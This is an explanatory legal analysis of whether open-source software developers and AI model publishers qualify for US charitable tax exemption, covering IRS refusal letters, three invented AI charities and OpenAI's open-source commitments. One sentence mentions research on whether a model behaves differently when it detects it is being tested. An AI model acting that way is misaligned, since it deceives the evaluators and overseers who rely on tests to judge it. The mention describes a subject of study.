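Charity has long included building and maintaining public works, and Yorba argued that free software is a modern example. The IRS traced this category to an English statute of 1601, which named the repair of bridges, ports and highways. It found that legal authorities since then had used "public works" to mean physical facilities ordinarily provided at public expense. It said software is intangible, depends on privately owned servers and can be altered by anyone. The IRS repeated most of this in the December letter.

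Some of its supporting reasons are weak:

- **Private use.** The IRS objected that anyone can put software to nonpublic uses. Delivery companies drive on public highways, and people go to public lakes for their own amusement.
- **Ownership.** It said that a public work must be completely in public ownership, while open-source developers keep their copyrights. For this it cited *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, a 2008 appeals court decision on open-source licences. Yet when Yorba relied on the same decision, the IRS objected that copyright law and tax law do not cover the same ground.
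- **Community.** It told Yorba that it had found no authority for "the proposition that the world is a community". Nelson thought this sounded like a line from a Douglas Adams novel. The IRS used the sentence again in 2021 and 2024, but in December 2025 it wrote only that public works must serve a community.

Nelson also complained of a catch-22. The IRS said Yorba's software was too widely available to serve a charitable class, but when Yorba argued that this made it a public work, the IRS replied that software could not be one.

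Leahey addresses the claim that a charity's product must be tangible by comparing open-source developers to a nonprofit that the IRS approved in a 1986 ruling. The nonprofit bought historic buildings, attached legal covenants limiting future changes, and resold them at market price. Leahey argues that its real output was paperwork. The covenants could also raise the value of neighbouring private property. The ruling shows that a charity can work through intangible things and that some private gain is acceptable. But each covenant protected a particular building that the public had an interest in preserving. Software has no equivalent building, so its developer must identify the public interest in some other way.

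The IRS was probably right to reject the argument that open-source software is a public work. "Public buildings, monuments, or works" most naturally means physical things, and an examiner handling a single application is poorly placed to extend the phrase. Leahey notes that NASA, the Defense Department and the IRS itself depend on open-source code, but governments depend on many products that are not public works. His evidence would better support an argument that a particular developer lessens the burdens of government, which is a separate charitable purpose. A developer whose public works argument fails can still qualify on other grounds.

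### Learning from source code

Yorba claimed to be educational because anyone could study its code. The IRS answered that people publish source code so that others can modify it and turn it into a working program, and that "anything learned by people studying the source code is incidental". It compared Yorba to a flying club that lent out aircraft without giving lessons, which the Tax Court had refused to treat as educational in 1980. In December the IRS made a milder argument, accepting that the anti-censorship group might do some educational work but saying that the group mainly developed and distributed software.

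Nelson's own experience is a counterexample to what the IRS told Yorba. At nine, he would interrupt a program written in BASIC, a language for beginners, type the command to display its code, and learn from reading it. He had no formal programming lessons until late in high school. Many programmers have learned in a similar way. The regulation does not require classes, so a museum can be educational even if visitors only look around.

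Still, a museum displays objects so that people will look at them. Yorba wrote its photo organiser for people who wanted to organise photos, most of whom would never open the source code. Yorba also told the IRS that training and teaching materials were an insubstantial part of its work. One reader of Nelson's post objected that if publishing something others could study were enough, an engineering firm could become educational by releasing its blueprints. The reader suggested that a developer might qualify if it spent nine times as long teaching with its code as writing it, roughly the reverse of how Yorba divided its time.

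The IRS's reasoning is therefore sound for most finished programs. It would be weaker for software that a developer wrote mainly for students to study. The IRS did not allow for that case in its remark to Yorba, because it treated all learning from source code as incidental without considering why the developer published it.

### Savings for companies

The remaining argument is that companies gain from free software because they would otherwise have to do their own research, write their own program or buy one. The IRS did not need to show that these companies had any connection to the applicant.

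The IRS needed to show that the benefit was more than incidental, and in December it made no real attempt. It reused wording about "providers and producers" from its *Determination Letter 202152021* (2021), which concerned a wireless network. That wording makes little sense for a program meant to help people get past website blocks.

Another problem with the argument is that it would apply equally to published medical research, which saves drug companies money, and to public roads, which save builders money. Free publication always spares somebody the cost of finding things out, yet the regulation treats publication as evidence that research serves the public.

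Gniady thinks the choice of licence can keep private benefit incidental. Share-alike licences, such as the GNU General Public License, require anyone who distributes a modified version of a program to release it on the same terms. A company can build on the work but must give its improvements to the public when it distributes them. Leahey would go further and reserve charitable status for developers that use these licences.

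This helps stop companies from turning a charity's code into a closed product, but it does much less about the savings that concern the IRS. A company that runs the software internally, without distributing it, generally has no duty to share anything and still avoids the cost of buying a program. Copyright owners can also release their own code again under different terms, as the IRS pointed out to Yorba.

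Yorba's case suggests that the licence matters little to examiners. Yorba had used the GNU Lesser General Public License, a milder share-alike licence. The IRS described its terms accurately but refused exemption without considering whether they limited the private benefit. A court might give those terms more weight, especially if it followed the distinction between benefits spread widely and benefits aimed at particular firms.

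### Refusals that rest on insiders' gains

Several other refusals have better support because the IRS could identify particular people or companies that stood to gain. In a comparable example from the regulation, a nonprofit teaches a programme that belongs to its president's company, pays the company royalties and lets it set the tuition fees. The nonprofit doesn't qualify for exemption, even if the royalties are reasonable, because the whole arrangement serves the president and the company.

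The 2021 wireless case is close to this. The applicant said on its website that its responsibilities included making it easy for others to produce and deploy the equipment of the company behind the network. The IRS had good reason to conclude that the group served the company, whatever licence it used.

The IRS's reasons in *Determination Letter 202405013* (2024) are more mixed. Its objection that donations would have improved an operating system whose copyrights a company owned is serious. It also objected that some donations would support board members who worked on the system, but this looks weaker because the IRS had recorded that their reimbursed expenses were generally small purchases of infrastructure.

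In July 2025 the IRS found that the applicant's funds would go to its founder, whose company was maintaining the software platform. The applicant had said that the company would bid for a paid contract once money became available. Such a plan deserves close examination, but the IRS treated the payment as settled and did not discuss whether the price would be fair, although several examples in the IRS regulation depend on whether insiders traded with a charity at fair market value.

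In all three cases the IRS also objected to unrestricted use. If a court rejected that objection, the 2021 refusal would probably stand, and so would the 2024 refusal because of the copyrights. The July 2025 refusal would depend on the founder's contract, which the applicant could have dropped or put under independent control. In *Determination Letter 202607023* (2026), about patches for mobile apps, the IRS's other ground was that the founding articles were too broad, which an applicant can usually fix by rewriting them. Yorba and the anti-censorship group had no comparable problem, so their refusals depend on the IRS's view of the software itself.

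None of these letters is precedent, so the IRS could not rely on its refusal of Yorba to defeat a later applicant in court. A judge would look to the statute, the regulation and earlier court decisions, which support the IRS's argument about routine product development more strongly than its argument about unrestricted use.

The IRS also did not base any of these refusals on danger to the public. The troubling uses it listed in December were commerce, recreation, personal use, campaigning and lobbying. It did not mention that a tool that hides a dissident's internet traffic can also hide a criminal's.

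## Would publishing an AI model pass the same tests?

No published IRS ruling or court decision appears to deal with a charity that releases model weights, so any answer has to be inferred from the regulation, older rulings on research and the refusals of similar applicants. On that evidence, the IRS would probably deny charitable status to an organization that only published weights. One that published a fully open model as part of its research and teaching would have a better case. One that kept its weights private for safety could probably qualify too, as long as it published what it learned.

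Revenue rulings carry more weight than refusal letters. The IRS's *Exempt Organizations Technical Guide TG 0* (2026), an overview for its staff, quotes an appeals court's remark that courts generally give revenue rulings "significant weight". A refusal letter may still persuade a later decision-maker if the facts are nearly the same. The revenue rulings on research are generally more favorable to an AI developer than the letters on software. But an examiner reviews an application long before a judge does, and the letters are the better guide to what examiners do.

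### The refusal of an AI competition organiser

The closest published decision seems to be the IRS's *Determination Letter 202422013* (2024), about a group that ran AI programming competitions. Anyone could enter for free. Teams wrote programs that played a game against each other, and the group published the game's code under an open-source licence. A company hosted the contests on its platform and supplied the computing, and its parent company gave most of the prize money. One of the hosting company's employees sat on the group's board. Sponsors could approach the best competitors with job offers.

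These ties to companies would probably have been enough for the IRS to reject the application. The IRS also objected that the group's work benefited "the entire for-profit industry that develops AI". It did not explain why a gain spread over a whole industry should count as private. If examiners took this objection literally, it would apply to almost any charity that publishes useful AI research.

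The IRS also decided that the work was not scientific, partly because the teams owned their programs and the public did not receive them. The IRS had recorded, however, that the teams released their code under open-source licences of their choice. The group did not protest, so nobody tested either point.

### Three invented charities

Suppose that three new charities apply for exemption. Each has trained a general-purpose language model, lives on gifts and has an independent board.

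- **Openhand** publishes its weights for anyone to use for any purpose, with a short note on how well the model performs.
- **Coursebook** publishes a fully open model, writes papers about how it trained the model, and runs free courses in which students train small versions of it.
- **Gatehouse** keeps its weights on its own computers. It lets vetted researchers inspect and fine-tune the model there, and publishes only the findings.

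| Ground or risk | Openhand | Coursebook | Gatehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific research | Weak, because the work looks like making a product | Fairly strong if experiments drive the work | Strong for its studies of how models behave |
| Results open to the public | Strong | Strong | Depends on full and prompt findings |
| Education | Weak | Fairly strong | Modest |
| Charitable class | Exposed | Exposed if its scientific and educational grounds fail | Exposed if its scientific ground fails |
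| Private benefit | Cloud hosts and rival developers | The same firms, set against a clearer public gain | Favoured researchers, funders or AI companies |

### Research or a product

Openhand trains its model with methods that other developers have already published, checks that it works and posts the files. An examiner would probably call this routine product development, however large the training run. The IRS concluded in its July 2025 letter, released that December, that the maker of anti-censorship software existed to create and publish "a specific product". That description fits a downloadable model at least as well as it fits the software.

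Coursebook trains models as experiments. For example, it might train ten small models on different mixtures of data, measure which of them learn arithmetic, and publish every result, including the failures. Applied research of this kind can qualify, but the budget is the weak point in Coursebook's case. If nine-tenths of the money pays for one large model that people download for everyday use, the IRS could treat that model as the product and the experiments as secondary. Coursebook would need to show that the large model is itself a tool for the research.

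Gatehouse has the simplest argument. Gatehouse might study whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested, which requires a hypothesis and an experiment. Few people would consider the resulting paper a commercial product.

### Teaching with the model

Openhand could argue that people learn from its weights. Nobody can learn much by reading the numbers, though, so this argument is weaker than the one Yorba made about source code, which failed.

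Coursebook does teach, but its courses would not qualify it for tax exemption if the IRS saw the model as a separate commercial activity. In *Determination Letter 202129017* (2021), the IRS denied exemption to a group that gave researchers free software for managing their work. The group also supplied schools with worksheets and lesson plans, and it increased its planned teaching, but the IRS still found that the software was a substantial nonexempt activity. Coursebook is safer if its students work on the model itself, because the model is then a teaching tool.

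A tool can sometimes qualify as charitable even if no teaching comes with it. In 1954 the Tax Court ruled that Forest Press, which maintained the Dewey Decimal system for arranging library books, was charitable. When Forest Press was formed, more than 90 per cent of US libraries already used the system, as did libraries in 42 countries. The court saw the system as an important aid to education and research. A fully open model that most university AI courses relied on would have a similar claim. A new applicant could not show anything like that level of use, although letters from universities planning to adopt the model might help.

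The IRS has read the Forest Press case narrowly. In *Determination Letter 201944016* (2019), it distinguished the case from that of a group whose software helped communities hold structured discussions and used AI to sort comments by topic. The IRS said the Dewey system had served the public interest exclusively, with only incidental benefits to private persons.

### Limiting who may use the model

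Openhand might try to answer the charitable-class objection by changing its licence so that only charities and public bodies could use the model for free. The discussion-software group had done almost exactly this, offering a free version to governments and 501(c)(3) organisations and selling a customisable version to everyone else.

The IRS refused it anyway. The agency held that providing free services to other organisations is not in itself exempt, even when the recipients are charities or governments. It also rejected the claim that the software lessened the burdens of government, because no government had shown that it considered running such discussions its job. Openhand would therefore give up its openness by restricting the licence, without securing its exemption. It would have a better argument if a public agency had asked for the model and would otherwise have had to build one.

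Gatehouse also has a restricted group of users, and vetted researchers are not needy, so it should not describe them as its beneficiaries. Its case is that the research advances science and that the public benefits through the published findings.

### Cloud hosts and rival developers

Large models need expensive hardware, so many people who want to use Openhand's model would rent access from a cloud company. The company can download the weights for free, run them and charge for every request. A rival AI developer can fine-tune the same weights and sell the result without paying to train a model from scratch.

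These gains may count as private benefit. In *Three new technical guides published*, an announcement to charities, the IRS warns that an organization fails if it primarily benefits outsiders who do not form a charitable class. Openhand could partly answer this by arguing that the benefit is incidental, since it cannot publish weights for everyone and keep them from cloud companies. But the companies' gain could be very large, and Openhand has done little to document a public gain to weigh against it. Coursebook can at least point to papers, students and reusable data.

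The risk grows if a charity helps particular firms. The discussion-software group gave free training to the consultants who would install its program for paying customers, and the IRS treated the training as a substantial private benefit. The group behind the software for doctors' offices, which the IRS refused exemption in *Determination Letter 201814010* (2018), had a similar problem with the vendors on its website. An AI charity could easily make the same mistake by giving one cloud company the weights a month early, sending engineers to make the model run faster on that company's chips, and listing the company as its recommended host. If the company had also donated the computing for training, an examiner could reasonably ask whether the charity was developing the model for the public or for the company.

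EY's *IRS rules organization developing bionic hand does not qualify for Section 501(c)(3)* (2018) warns that technology that looks open may in substance be a collaboration among commercial users and developers. Openhand and Coursebook can reduce this suspicion by releasing weights to everyone at the same time and charging firms a fair price for any individual help.

Gatehouse has fewer problems with hosts, because nobody outside can run its model commercially. But if the researchers it admitted were mostly staff of the AI companies that funded it, an examiner could compare those companies to the favoured manufacturers in the IRS's 1965 ruling on farm machinery. Publishing its entry conditions and applying them equally to university students and company scientists would weaken the comparison.

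Charging for access creates another risk. In *Determination Letter 202221009* (2022), the IRS saw a commercial operation in a cooperative's plan to charge accounts by number of users for certain features of its open-source tools. Coursebook might sell hosted access to pay for its courses. The regulation allows a business that furthers an exempt purpose, so discounted access for classrooms is easier to defend than a general subscription priced like its commercial rivals.

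### Open results and open use

The IRS gives charities conflicting guidance on openness. Its regulation favours results that are available "to the public on a nondiscriminatory basis", which helps Openhand more than Gatehouse. But in its letters refusing software applicants, the agency counts the same openness against them.

The two positions are compatible if openness helps only once an activity qualifies as scientific research. On this reading, Openhand does not qualify, so its openness does not help. Coursebook qualifies, and commercial use of its results should not change that.

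The IRS has not always reasoned this way. In its 2021 refusal of the research-management software, it counted possible use by commercial and recreational researchers against the applicant. The commentary *More 501(c)(3) Rejections* notes another possible objection, that users kept their own research data and had no duty to share it. The author thought the application could plausibly have succeeded, and suggested that such groups require users to publish data produced with the software.

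An AI charity could adapt that suggestion and keep an open licence. Coursebook might give researchers free computing time on condition that they publish their results. Gatehouse could require the researchers it admits to publish theirs, subject to a safety review. Neither condition would bind someone who only downloaded Coursebook's weights, but each would give an examiner evidence of a public purpose.

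A licence can restrict how a model is used and still be "nondiscriminatory". One that forbids everyone to use the model for fraud or weapons treats all users alike, so it might satisfy the regulation even though it would not count as open source. No ruling on model licences confirms this.

### Does withholding weights for safety endanger exemption?

The main authority on withheld research is the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 76-296* (1976). It concerned an exempt scientific organisation that did research for companies under contract. The companies paid for the work and received the patents.

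In one situation, the organisation published its results during the work or soon after it ended, waiting only long enough for the sponsor to apply for patents. The IRS accepted this as research in the public interest. In the other, the organisation agreed to keep results secret to protect the sponsor's processes, or to delay publication so the sponsor could control the timing of the news. The IRS held that this research was not in the public interest.

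The organisation kept its exemption, and the rest of its work still qualified. The IRS classed the secret projects as an unrelated business, and exempt bodies generally pay tax on profits from such a business. A charity that kept only a few projects secret would therefore not necessarily lose its status, though it might if it kept nearly everything secret.

Gatehouse differs from the organisation in the ruling because no sponsor has asked for secrecy. An IRS audit guide describes disqualifying delay as typically serving a sponsor's business interest. Danger to the public is a much better reason for a charity to delay. But the ruling contains no safety exception, so Gatehouse would have to argue from the ruling's reasoning.

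An examiner would also have good grounds to check whether safety was the real reason for withholding the weights. If a charity says its weights are too dangerous to publish but sells access to the model, secrecy protects its income as well as the public. Risk assessments written before the decision would help support the charity's claim, especially if it had applied the same standard to models that earned nothing.

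#### What has to be published

The 1976 ruling requires a publication to be reasonably prompt and to disclose substantially all the information about the results that would be useful or beneficial to the interested public. Whether this includes weights depends on what the research was about. Gatehouse studies how models behave, so its results are its findings about that behavior, and the model is closer to laboratory equipment. If a charity researches how to build a more capable model, the weights are much closer to being the result.

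Gatehouse might add that dangerous details are not "beneficial" to publish. This has some force, but the ruling's wording is "useful or beneficial", and a dangerous detail can be useful. It would be safer for Gatehouse to publish its methods, measurements and failures in enough depth for other researchers to judge them, and to leave out only details whose omission it can explain.

Delaying release is easier to defend than permanent secrecy. The only delay the IRS discussed with approval was the time needed to secure patents or copyrights, but a few months of safety testing seems modest by comparison.

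#### The rule on retained rights

A more serious obstacle is that the regulation bars scientific organisations from keeping the patents, copyrights, processes or formulae from their research to themselves, even if their motives are good.

It is unclear whether weights fall within those four words. A training method is a process, but the weights are numbers that a computer produced. They may not be protected by copyright, and calling them a "formula" stretches its usual meaning. Gatehouse could argue that it retains none of the listed rights in the weights. An examiner could answer that the rule is meant to stop research bodies from hoarding their results, and that a trained model is such a result.

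Gatehouse could claim that gated access makes the model available on a nondiscriminatory basis if it lets any qualified researcher apply and judges everyone by the same published conditions. The regulation also allows some exclusive licences, which suggests that its drafters did not think wider access was always better for the public, although they were probably thinking of inventions that no company would develop without exclusive rights.

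#### Research directed toward benefiting the public

Instead of making its results open, Gatehouse could show that its research is directed toward benefiting the public. In *Rev. Rul. 69-526* (1969), the IRS accepted a group of physicians who studied heart defects and published treatments. Gatehouse could argue that finding and preventing dangerous behaviour in AI models is similar, since this work aims to protect people who will never read its papers.

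This ground would help Gatehouse most if an examiner thought its access rules were too narrow. The rule on retained rights would still apply, because it covers scientific organisations however they show public interest.

Research done for a government also qualifies. The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 65-60* (1965) concerned social science research under government contracts, where agencies cleared more than 90 per cent of the material in the reports for public release. The regulation does not set a minimum share of government research that must be published. A contract to study a model's ability to help with weapons might therefore support Gatehouse's claim even if much of the report stayed secret, but the research in the 1965 ruling was far more open.

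Gatehouse could also rely on a different exempt purpose, such as education, because the retained-rights rule bars a body only from qualifying as a scientific organisation. Switching purposes would achieve little by itself, because the public has to benefit either way. The IRS explained in *Rev. Rul. 71-506* (1971) that "educational" and "scientific" both take their meaning from the general law of charity.

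Openhand might be the charity most at risk from withholding a model for safety, because publishing weights is all it does and it would have nothing else to show an examiner. Coursebook could hold back one model and still point to its papers, data and classes.

### Safety evaluation as testing for public safety

The tax exemption for public safety testing is narrow, although it seems to suit a body that checks AI models. In 1943 an appeals court held that Underwriters' Laboratories, which tested products for safety, was a commercial testing laboratory and served no scientific purpose. Congress responded in 1954 by adding public safety testing to the tax-exempt purposes.

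The IRS's *Exempt Organizations Technical Guide TG 3-27* (2025) limits the category to consumer products, which individuals or households buy for personal use. A chatbot subscription could fit. A model that companies use to process invoices looks more like the cargo containers in a 1978 ruling, in which the IRS denied an exemption to the organization testing them because shippers used the containers in business. Model weights released for free are harder to classify because nobody buys them, though an examiner might accept personal use at home as enough.

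Who orders the tests also matters. If AI companies paid Gatehouse to test their models before launch, the work would resemble the drug testing that the IRS refused to exempt in 1968. Gatehouse would have a stronger case if it chose popular chatbots itself, tested them against a public standard and published the scores. Openhand could not qualify on this ground by testing its own model, because that testing is part of making the model.

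Even if the claim succeeded, Gatehouse would lose deductible gifts. A private foundation's grant for such testing also doesn't count towards the foundation's required charitable spending, and the law treats it as a taxable expenditure. Gatehouse would be better off presenting its development of new evaluation methods as scientific research, if that description was accurate. Running the same established test on every new model would be harder to present as research.

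### Illegality and public policy

The tax tests concern purpose and private gain, not total harm. If Openhand's model helped a thousand doctors and ten fraudsters, neither count would determine Openhand's tax status.

The law denies exemption to a body that has an illegal purpose or engages in substantial illegal activity. In a 1975 ruling, the IRS refused exemption to a peace group whose main activity was sponsoring protests at which it urged demonstrators to break local laws. The group's aim was peaceful, but it planned the offences itself, whereas a publisher of model weights does not plan the crimes that strangers commit with them. Openhand's exemption would be in danger if it built a model to help people commit fraud, or if it repeatedly published models whose release was illegal.

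A charity can also lose its tax exemption for conduct against established public policy. In *Bob Jones University v. United States* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a university that banned interracial dating among its students and a school that refused to admit most Black children were not entitled to tax exemption. The Court reasoned that an institution whose conduct violates fundamental public policy cannot be charitable, but warned officials to reach this conclusion only where there is no doubt about the policy. By then, Congress, the courts and the president had all condemned racial discrimination in education.

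There is far less agreement about the open release of AI models. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models, while other officials and researchers worried about their misuse. Even if a particular release was reckless, it would be hard to show that it violated a settled national policy. A clear federal ban on publishing certain models could change this, but the IRS would then probably rely on the release being illegal rather than on public policy.

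### Charities that already publish models

Ai2 and EleutherAI are both 501(c)(3) organisations. The Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen founded Ai2 in Seattle in 2014, and EleutherAI began as an online group of volunteers in 2020. Both have published models with their training data, code and research papers, so they resemble Coursebook much more than Openhand.

The tax-exempt status of Ai2 and EleutherAI shows that an organization can publish weights and hold an exemption at the same time, but not that the IRS examined model release and approved it. Ai2 was a general AI research institute for years before it released its OLMo language models in 2024. EleutherAI is the more useful example because it was already known for publishing models when it set up its nonprofit institute in 2023, but the IRS might still have based the exemption on its research rather than its published models.

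Recognizing one charity also does not commit the IRS to approving other applicants. Yorba pointed to earlier approvals, but they did not help its case. The IRS could also re-examine an already recognized charity whose activities had moved away from those described in its application.

A new applicant can learn more from an exempt organization's application and the IRS's reply than from its exempt status alone. US law generally requires the organization to let the public inspect both. Coursebook could ask EleutherAI for them and see whether the application presented the models as research results, teaching tools or something else.

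## What did OpenAI's charity promise about open source, and could anyone enforce it?

OpenAI's tax application is among those the public can read. OpenAI gave reporters a copy, and the Associated Press article *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* quotes the application's main promises. OpenAI also appears to be the only safety-minded AI charity whose openness has been disputed in court.

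### What OpenAI told the IRS

In the application, OpenAI called regular sharing of its research "central to the mission". It promised to post its findings online regularly and to release its software "under open source software licenses". It did not plan to develop commercial products or enter joint ventures with for-profit companies, and it intended to make its research freely available "on a nondiscriminatory basis". That phrase comes from the regulation on scientific research, so the drafter probably had the legal tests in mind.

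OpenAI also said it would keep ownership of any intellectual property it developed. Open-source developers normally do this, but keeping ownership left OpenAI free to stop granting licences later.

The IRS approved OpenAI's application in about two months, while Yorba had waited almost five years for a refusal. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's attorney general, dates the application 1 September 2016 and includes the IRS's approval letter of 3 November. The letter gives no reasons, so nobody can tell whether the open-source promise helped. But OpenAI's plans looked more like research than Yorba's photo organiser did. They included training a program to solve many different games and building a robot that could do housework.

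A charity's application describes its plans, which can change. Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer who advises nonprofits, told the Associated Press that OpenAI's application looked typical and that a charity must report later changes on its annual tax returns, which OpenAI did. Members of the public cannot sue to hold a charity to its stated plans.

### The sentence in the 2015 certificate

OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, filed in Delaware on 8 December 2015, matters more because it sets the purposes for which the directors may use the charity's property. Under its third article, the charity's specific purpose is to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology. The article also states that the technology "will benefit the public" and that the corporation "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable".

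"Will" imposes some kind of duty, so the directors could not ignore the sentence. But the duty is only to "seek", which means to make an effort. A board could claim to have made that effort if it seriously considered releasing each model and decided against it, but not if it never discussed the question.

"Open source" presumably had its ordinary meaning among programmers in 2015. "Technology" is broad enough to cover model weights, but the sentence does not cover "all" technology, so OpenAI could argue that it complied by releasing some of its work.

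The phrase "for the public benefit" is ambiguous. It may only explain why OpenAI would release its technology, on the assumption that release helps people. Or it may limit the duty to releases that would benefit the public, which would exclude a model likely to do more harm than good. The second reading fits the rest of the article better, since the promise that the technology will benefit the public is unqualified.

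The phrase "when applicable" gives the directors the most discretion, because it is unclear what has to apply. The drafter could have written "when safe" to create a safety exception, or "when appropriate" to grant general discretion. Neither the certificate nor the bylaws define the phrase, and the bylaws put all the corporation's powers under the board, so the directors decide what it means. They could reasonably consider danger and cost, but they could not read "when applicable" as "never", because the sentence would then have no effect, and courts try to avoid such readings.

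A critic could also cite the fifth article, which "irrevocably" dedicates the charity's property to the purposes in the third article, where the open-source sentence appears. The critic could argue that openness was therefore one of the purposes for which early donors gave their money. OpenAI could answer that the sentence only describes a method, and that the purpose is to fund AI technology that benefits the public. OpenAI's answer is stronger, since it would be odd to dedicate property irrevocably to something the charity need only attempt when applicable.

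The directors could also change the certificate without anyone else's vote, because the bylaws make them the corporation's only members and give members the vote on amendments. In 2017 the directors included Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk, its largest early donor.

OpenAI described its openness differently in different documents.

| Document | What OpenAI wrote about openness | Who could act on it |
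|---|---|---|
| Certificate, December 2015 | It "will seek to open source technology" when applicable | Attorneys general and directors |
| Tax application, September 2016 | It will share software under open-source licences | The IRS |
| California registration, August 2017 | It "wants to openly share its plans and capabilities" | California's attorney general |
| Charter, April 2018 | It publishes most of its research but expects to publish less | Nobody directly |

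The firmest wording was in the tax application, which is also the document that OpenAI could most easily depart from.

### From open research to closed models

OpenAI's founders discussed becoming less open before they applied for tax exemption. On 2 January 2016, less than a month after the charity was incorporated, Musk forwarded his co-founders an essay about the dangers of open AI research. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, replied that publishing everything could help an unscrupulous group with enough hardware build an unsafe AI. He thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI, and wrote that "it's totally OK to not share the science". He took the "open" in OpenAI to mean that everyone should benefit from AI after somebody had built it. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI published the emails in 2024, after Musk first sued.

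Sutskever also wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term, because it helped with recruitment. The tax application eight months later may therefore have described OpenAI's immediate plans accurately. But OpenAI told the IRS that sharing was central to its mission when at least two founders saw it as temporary.

OpenAI made the expected change public in April 2018 in its Charter, a statement of principles for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It wrote that it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", but that it also expected to share more research on safety, policy and standards.

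OpenAI first acted on this warning with GPT-2, a text-generating model it announced in February 2019. It published a small version and withheld the full one, saying people might use it to produce fake news, spam or impersonations. Some researchers dismissed the caution as publicity. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages and published the full model in November 2019, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

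Wikipedia's *Open-source artificial intelligence* notes that OpenAI never publicly released the weights of its next model, GPT-3, which came out in 2020. Customers paid to use GPT-3 through OpenAI's service, and Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to the underlying technology. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023, it also withheld the model's size, its design and details of its training. OpenAI continued to publish the weights of some other models, including Whisper, which transcribes speech.

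OpenAI also deleted the open-source sentence from its certificate. KTVU's *Live updates*, a local broadcaster's reports from the 2026 trial, paraphrase the defence's closing argument as dating the amendment to 2022. The amended purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, including by conducting or funding AI research. The charity may also support efforts to distribute the technology and its benefits safely, but the clause no longer mentions open source. If the old sentence already let the directors keep everything closed, deleting it did little more than remove a sentence that critics could quote.

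In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, after testing what a malicious user could do by fine-tuning them. Fortune (2025) pointed out that OpenAI still kept secret the training data and methods behind its most advanced models, so the release was far from fully open.

### Safety or commerce

The early evidence supports OpenAI's claim that it became less open for safety reasons. Sutskever gave his reason before OpenAI had a product to sell, and the Charter came almost a year before the charity created a for-profit subsidiary. OpenAI also treated GPT-2 much as a cautious charity should. It held back the larger versions, watched for misuse, and released them after finding little misuse. OpenAI wasn't selling GPT-2, so it had no sales to protect by keeping the model secret.

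The commercial explanation becomes stronger from March 2019, when OpenAI created the subsidiary. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) says that by 2018 the board saw the rising cost of computing as a threat to the charity's mission, and that donations could never have covered that cost. GPT-3 needed more than 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1, released two years earlier. Investors who pay for training on that scale have an interest in keeping rivals from downloading the resulting model.

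OpenAI itself gave both commercial and safety reasons for being less open. When it began selling access to its models in 2020, it said that the income would pay for research, that few outsiders could afford to run such large models, and that a hosted service made it easier to respond to misuse. It later cited both competition and safety for withholding details of GPT-4. Sutskever told The Verge at the time that competition mattered more than safety in that decision, though he expected this to change. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly.

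The safety explanation is hardest to defend for GPT-3. OpenAI kept its weights private long after other developers had published stronger models. By then, releasing them would have added very little to what a criminal could already do, while researchers could still have learned something from them. OpenAI might have seen no reason to publish an outdated model, but that would mean it was no longer seeking to open source its technology.

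OpenAI's return to open weights followed changes in the market. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong open-weight model. Tech Brew (2025) reports that Altman then said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. Experts told the outlet that competition from open models prompted the planned release, since businesses in regulated industries increasingly wanted models they could use without sending sensitive data elsewhere. OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* argues that shared tools improve faster when many developers work on them, and that widely used American models give the United States influence abroad. Neither argument depends on the models having become safer to release.

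According to KTVU, the defence gave another reason at trial, saying that OpenAI had removed the open-source sentence to avoid speeding up its competitors' progress. This fits either explanation, since OpenAI could have wanted to keep its methods from reckless rivals for fear of a race to build dangerous AI, or from all rivals for ordinary commercial reasons. It did take the danger of a race seriously enough to promise in its Charter that if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it.

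*Open for Business* (2023), an academic paper on how technology companies use the word "open", traces how OpenAI's position on openness changed as it moved from a nonprofit to a for-profit partnered with Microsoft. The timing suggests a commercial motive but does not prove one, because the models were also becoming more capable in those years.

OpenAI also says it shares AI's benefits through ChatGPT, which has a free version. It told California's attorney general that more than 500 million people were using the service. This kind of sharing matches what Sutskever meant by "open" in 2016, and it may well serve a mission of benefiting humanity. But it is a poor substitute for open source, because OpenAI can change the terms or withdraw the service whenever it likes.

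Safety concerns therefore probably explain OpenAI's decisions up to 2019. Commercial pressure explains most of its later decisions at least as well as safety does, though the two motives often supported the same choices.

### Who can hold a charity to its purpose

US law leaves enforcement against charities mainly to state attorneys general, because a charity's beneficiaries are the public and it has no shareholders who could sue directors for misusing its assets. Attorneys general can investigate a charity, sue its directors and ask a court to recover its assets.

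The attorneys general of Delaware and California oversee OpenAI. Delaware's does so because OpenAI incorporated there. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement with OpenAI about its restructuring, explains that California's authority also covers charities from other states that do business or hold assets in California.

Few other people can sue. A director can, and in 1964 the California Supreme Court let a minority of a charity's trustees sue the majority for misusing its assets. Donors usually can only if their gift came with a condition or a statute gives them the right. The IRS can withdraw a charity's tax exemption, but it cannot make the charity publish anything. Everyone else has to persuade an attorney general to act. In April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general to protect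 OpenAI's charitable assets.

The directors owe duties to the charity, its mission and the public it is meant to benefit. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to act for the charity's purpose, not for their own gain or anyone else's. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court held that judges should not second-guess the wisdom of a charity's decisions if its directors have met these duties.

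This deference makes a sentence like OpenAI's very hard to enforce. Suppose a board commissions tests of a new model, hears that it could help someone make a weapon, and votes to keep the weights private. A court would almost certainly let that decision stand, even if outside experts thought the tests exaggerated the danger. Now suppose the directors own shares in the subsidiary that sells the model, and their minutes discuss only revenue. An attorney general could then argue that they had put private gain before the mission. The case would depend much more on the conflict of interest than on the words "open source".

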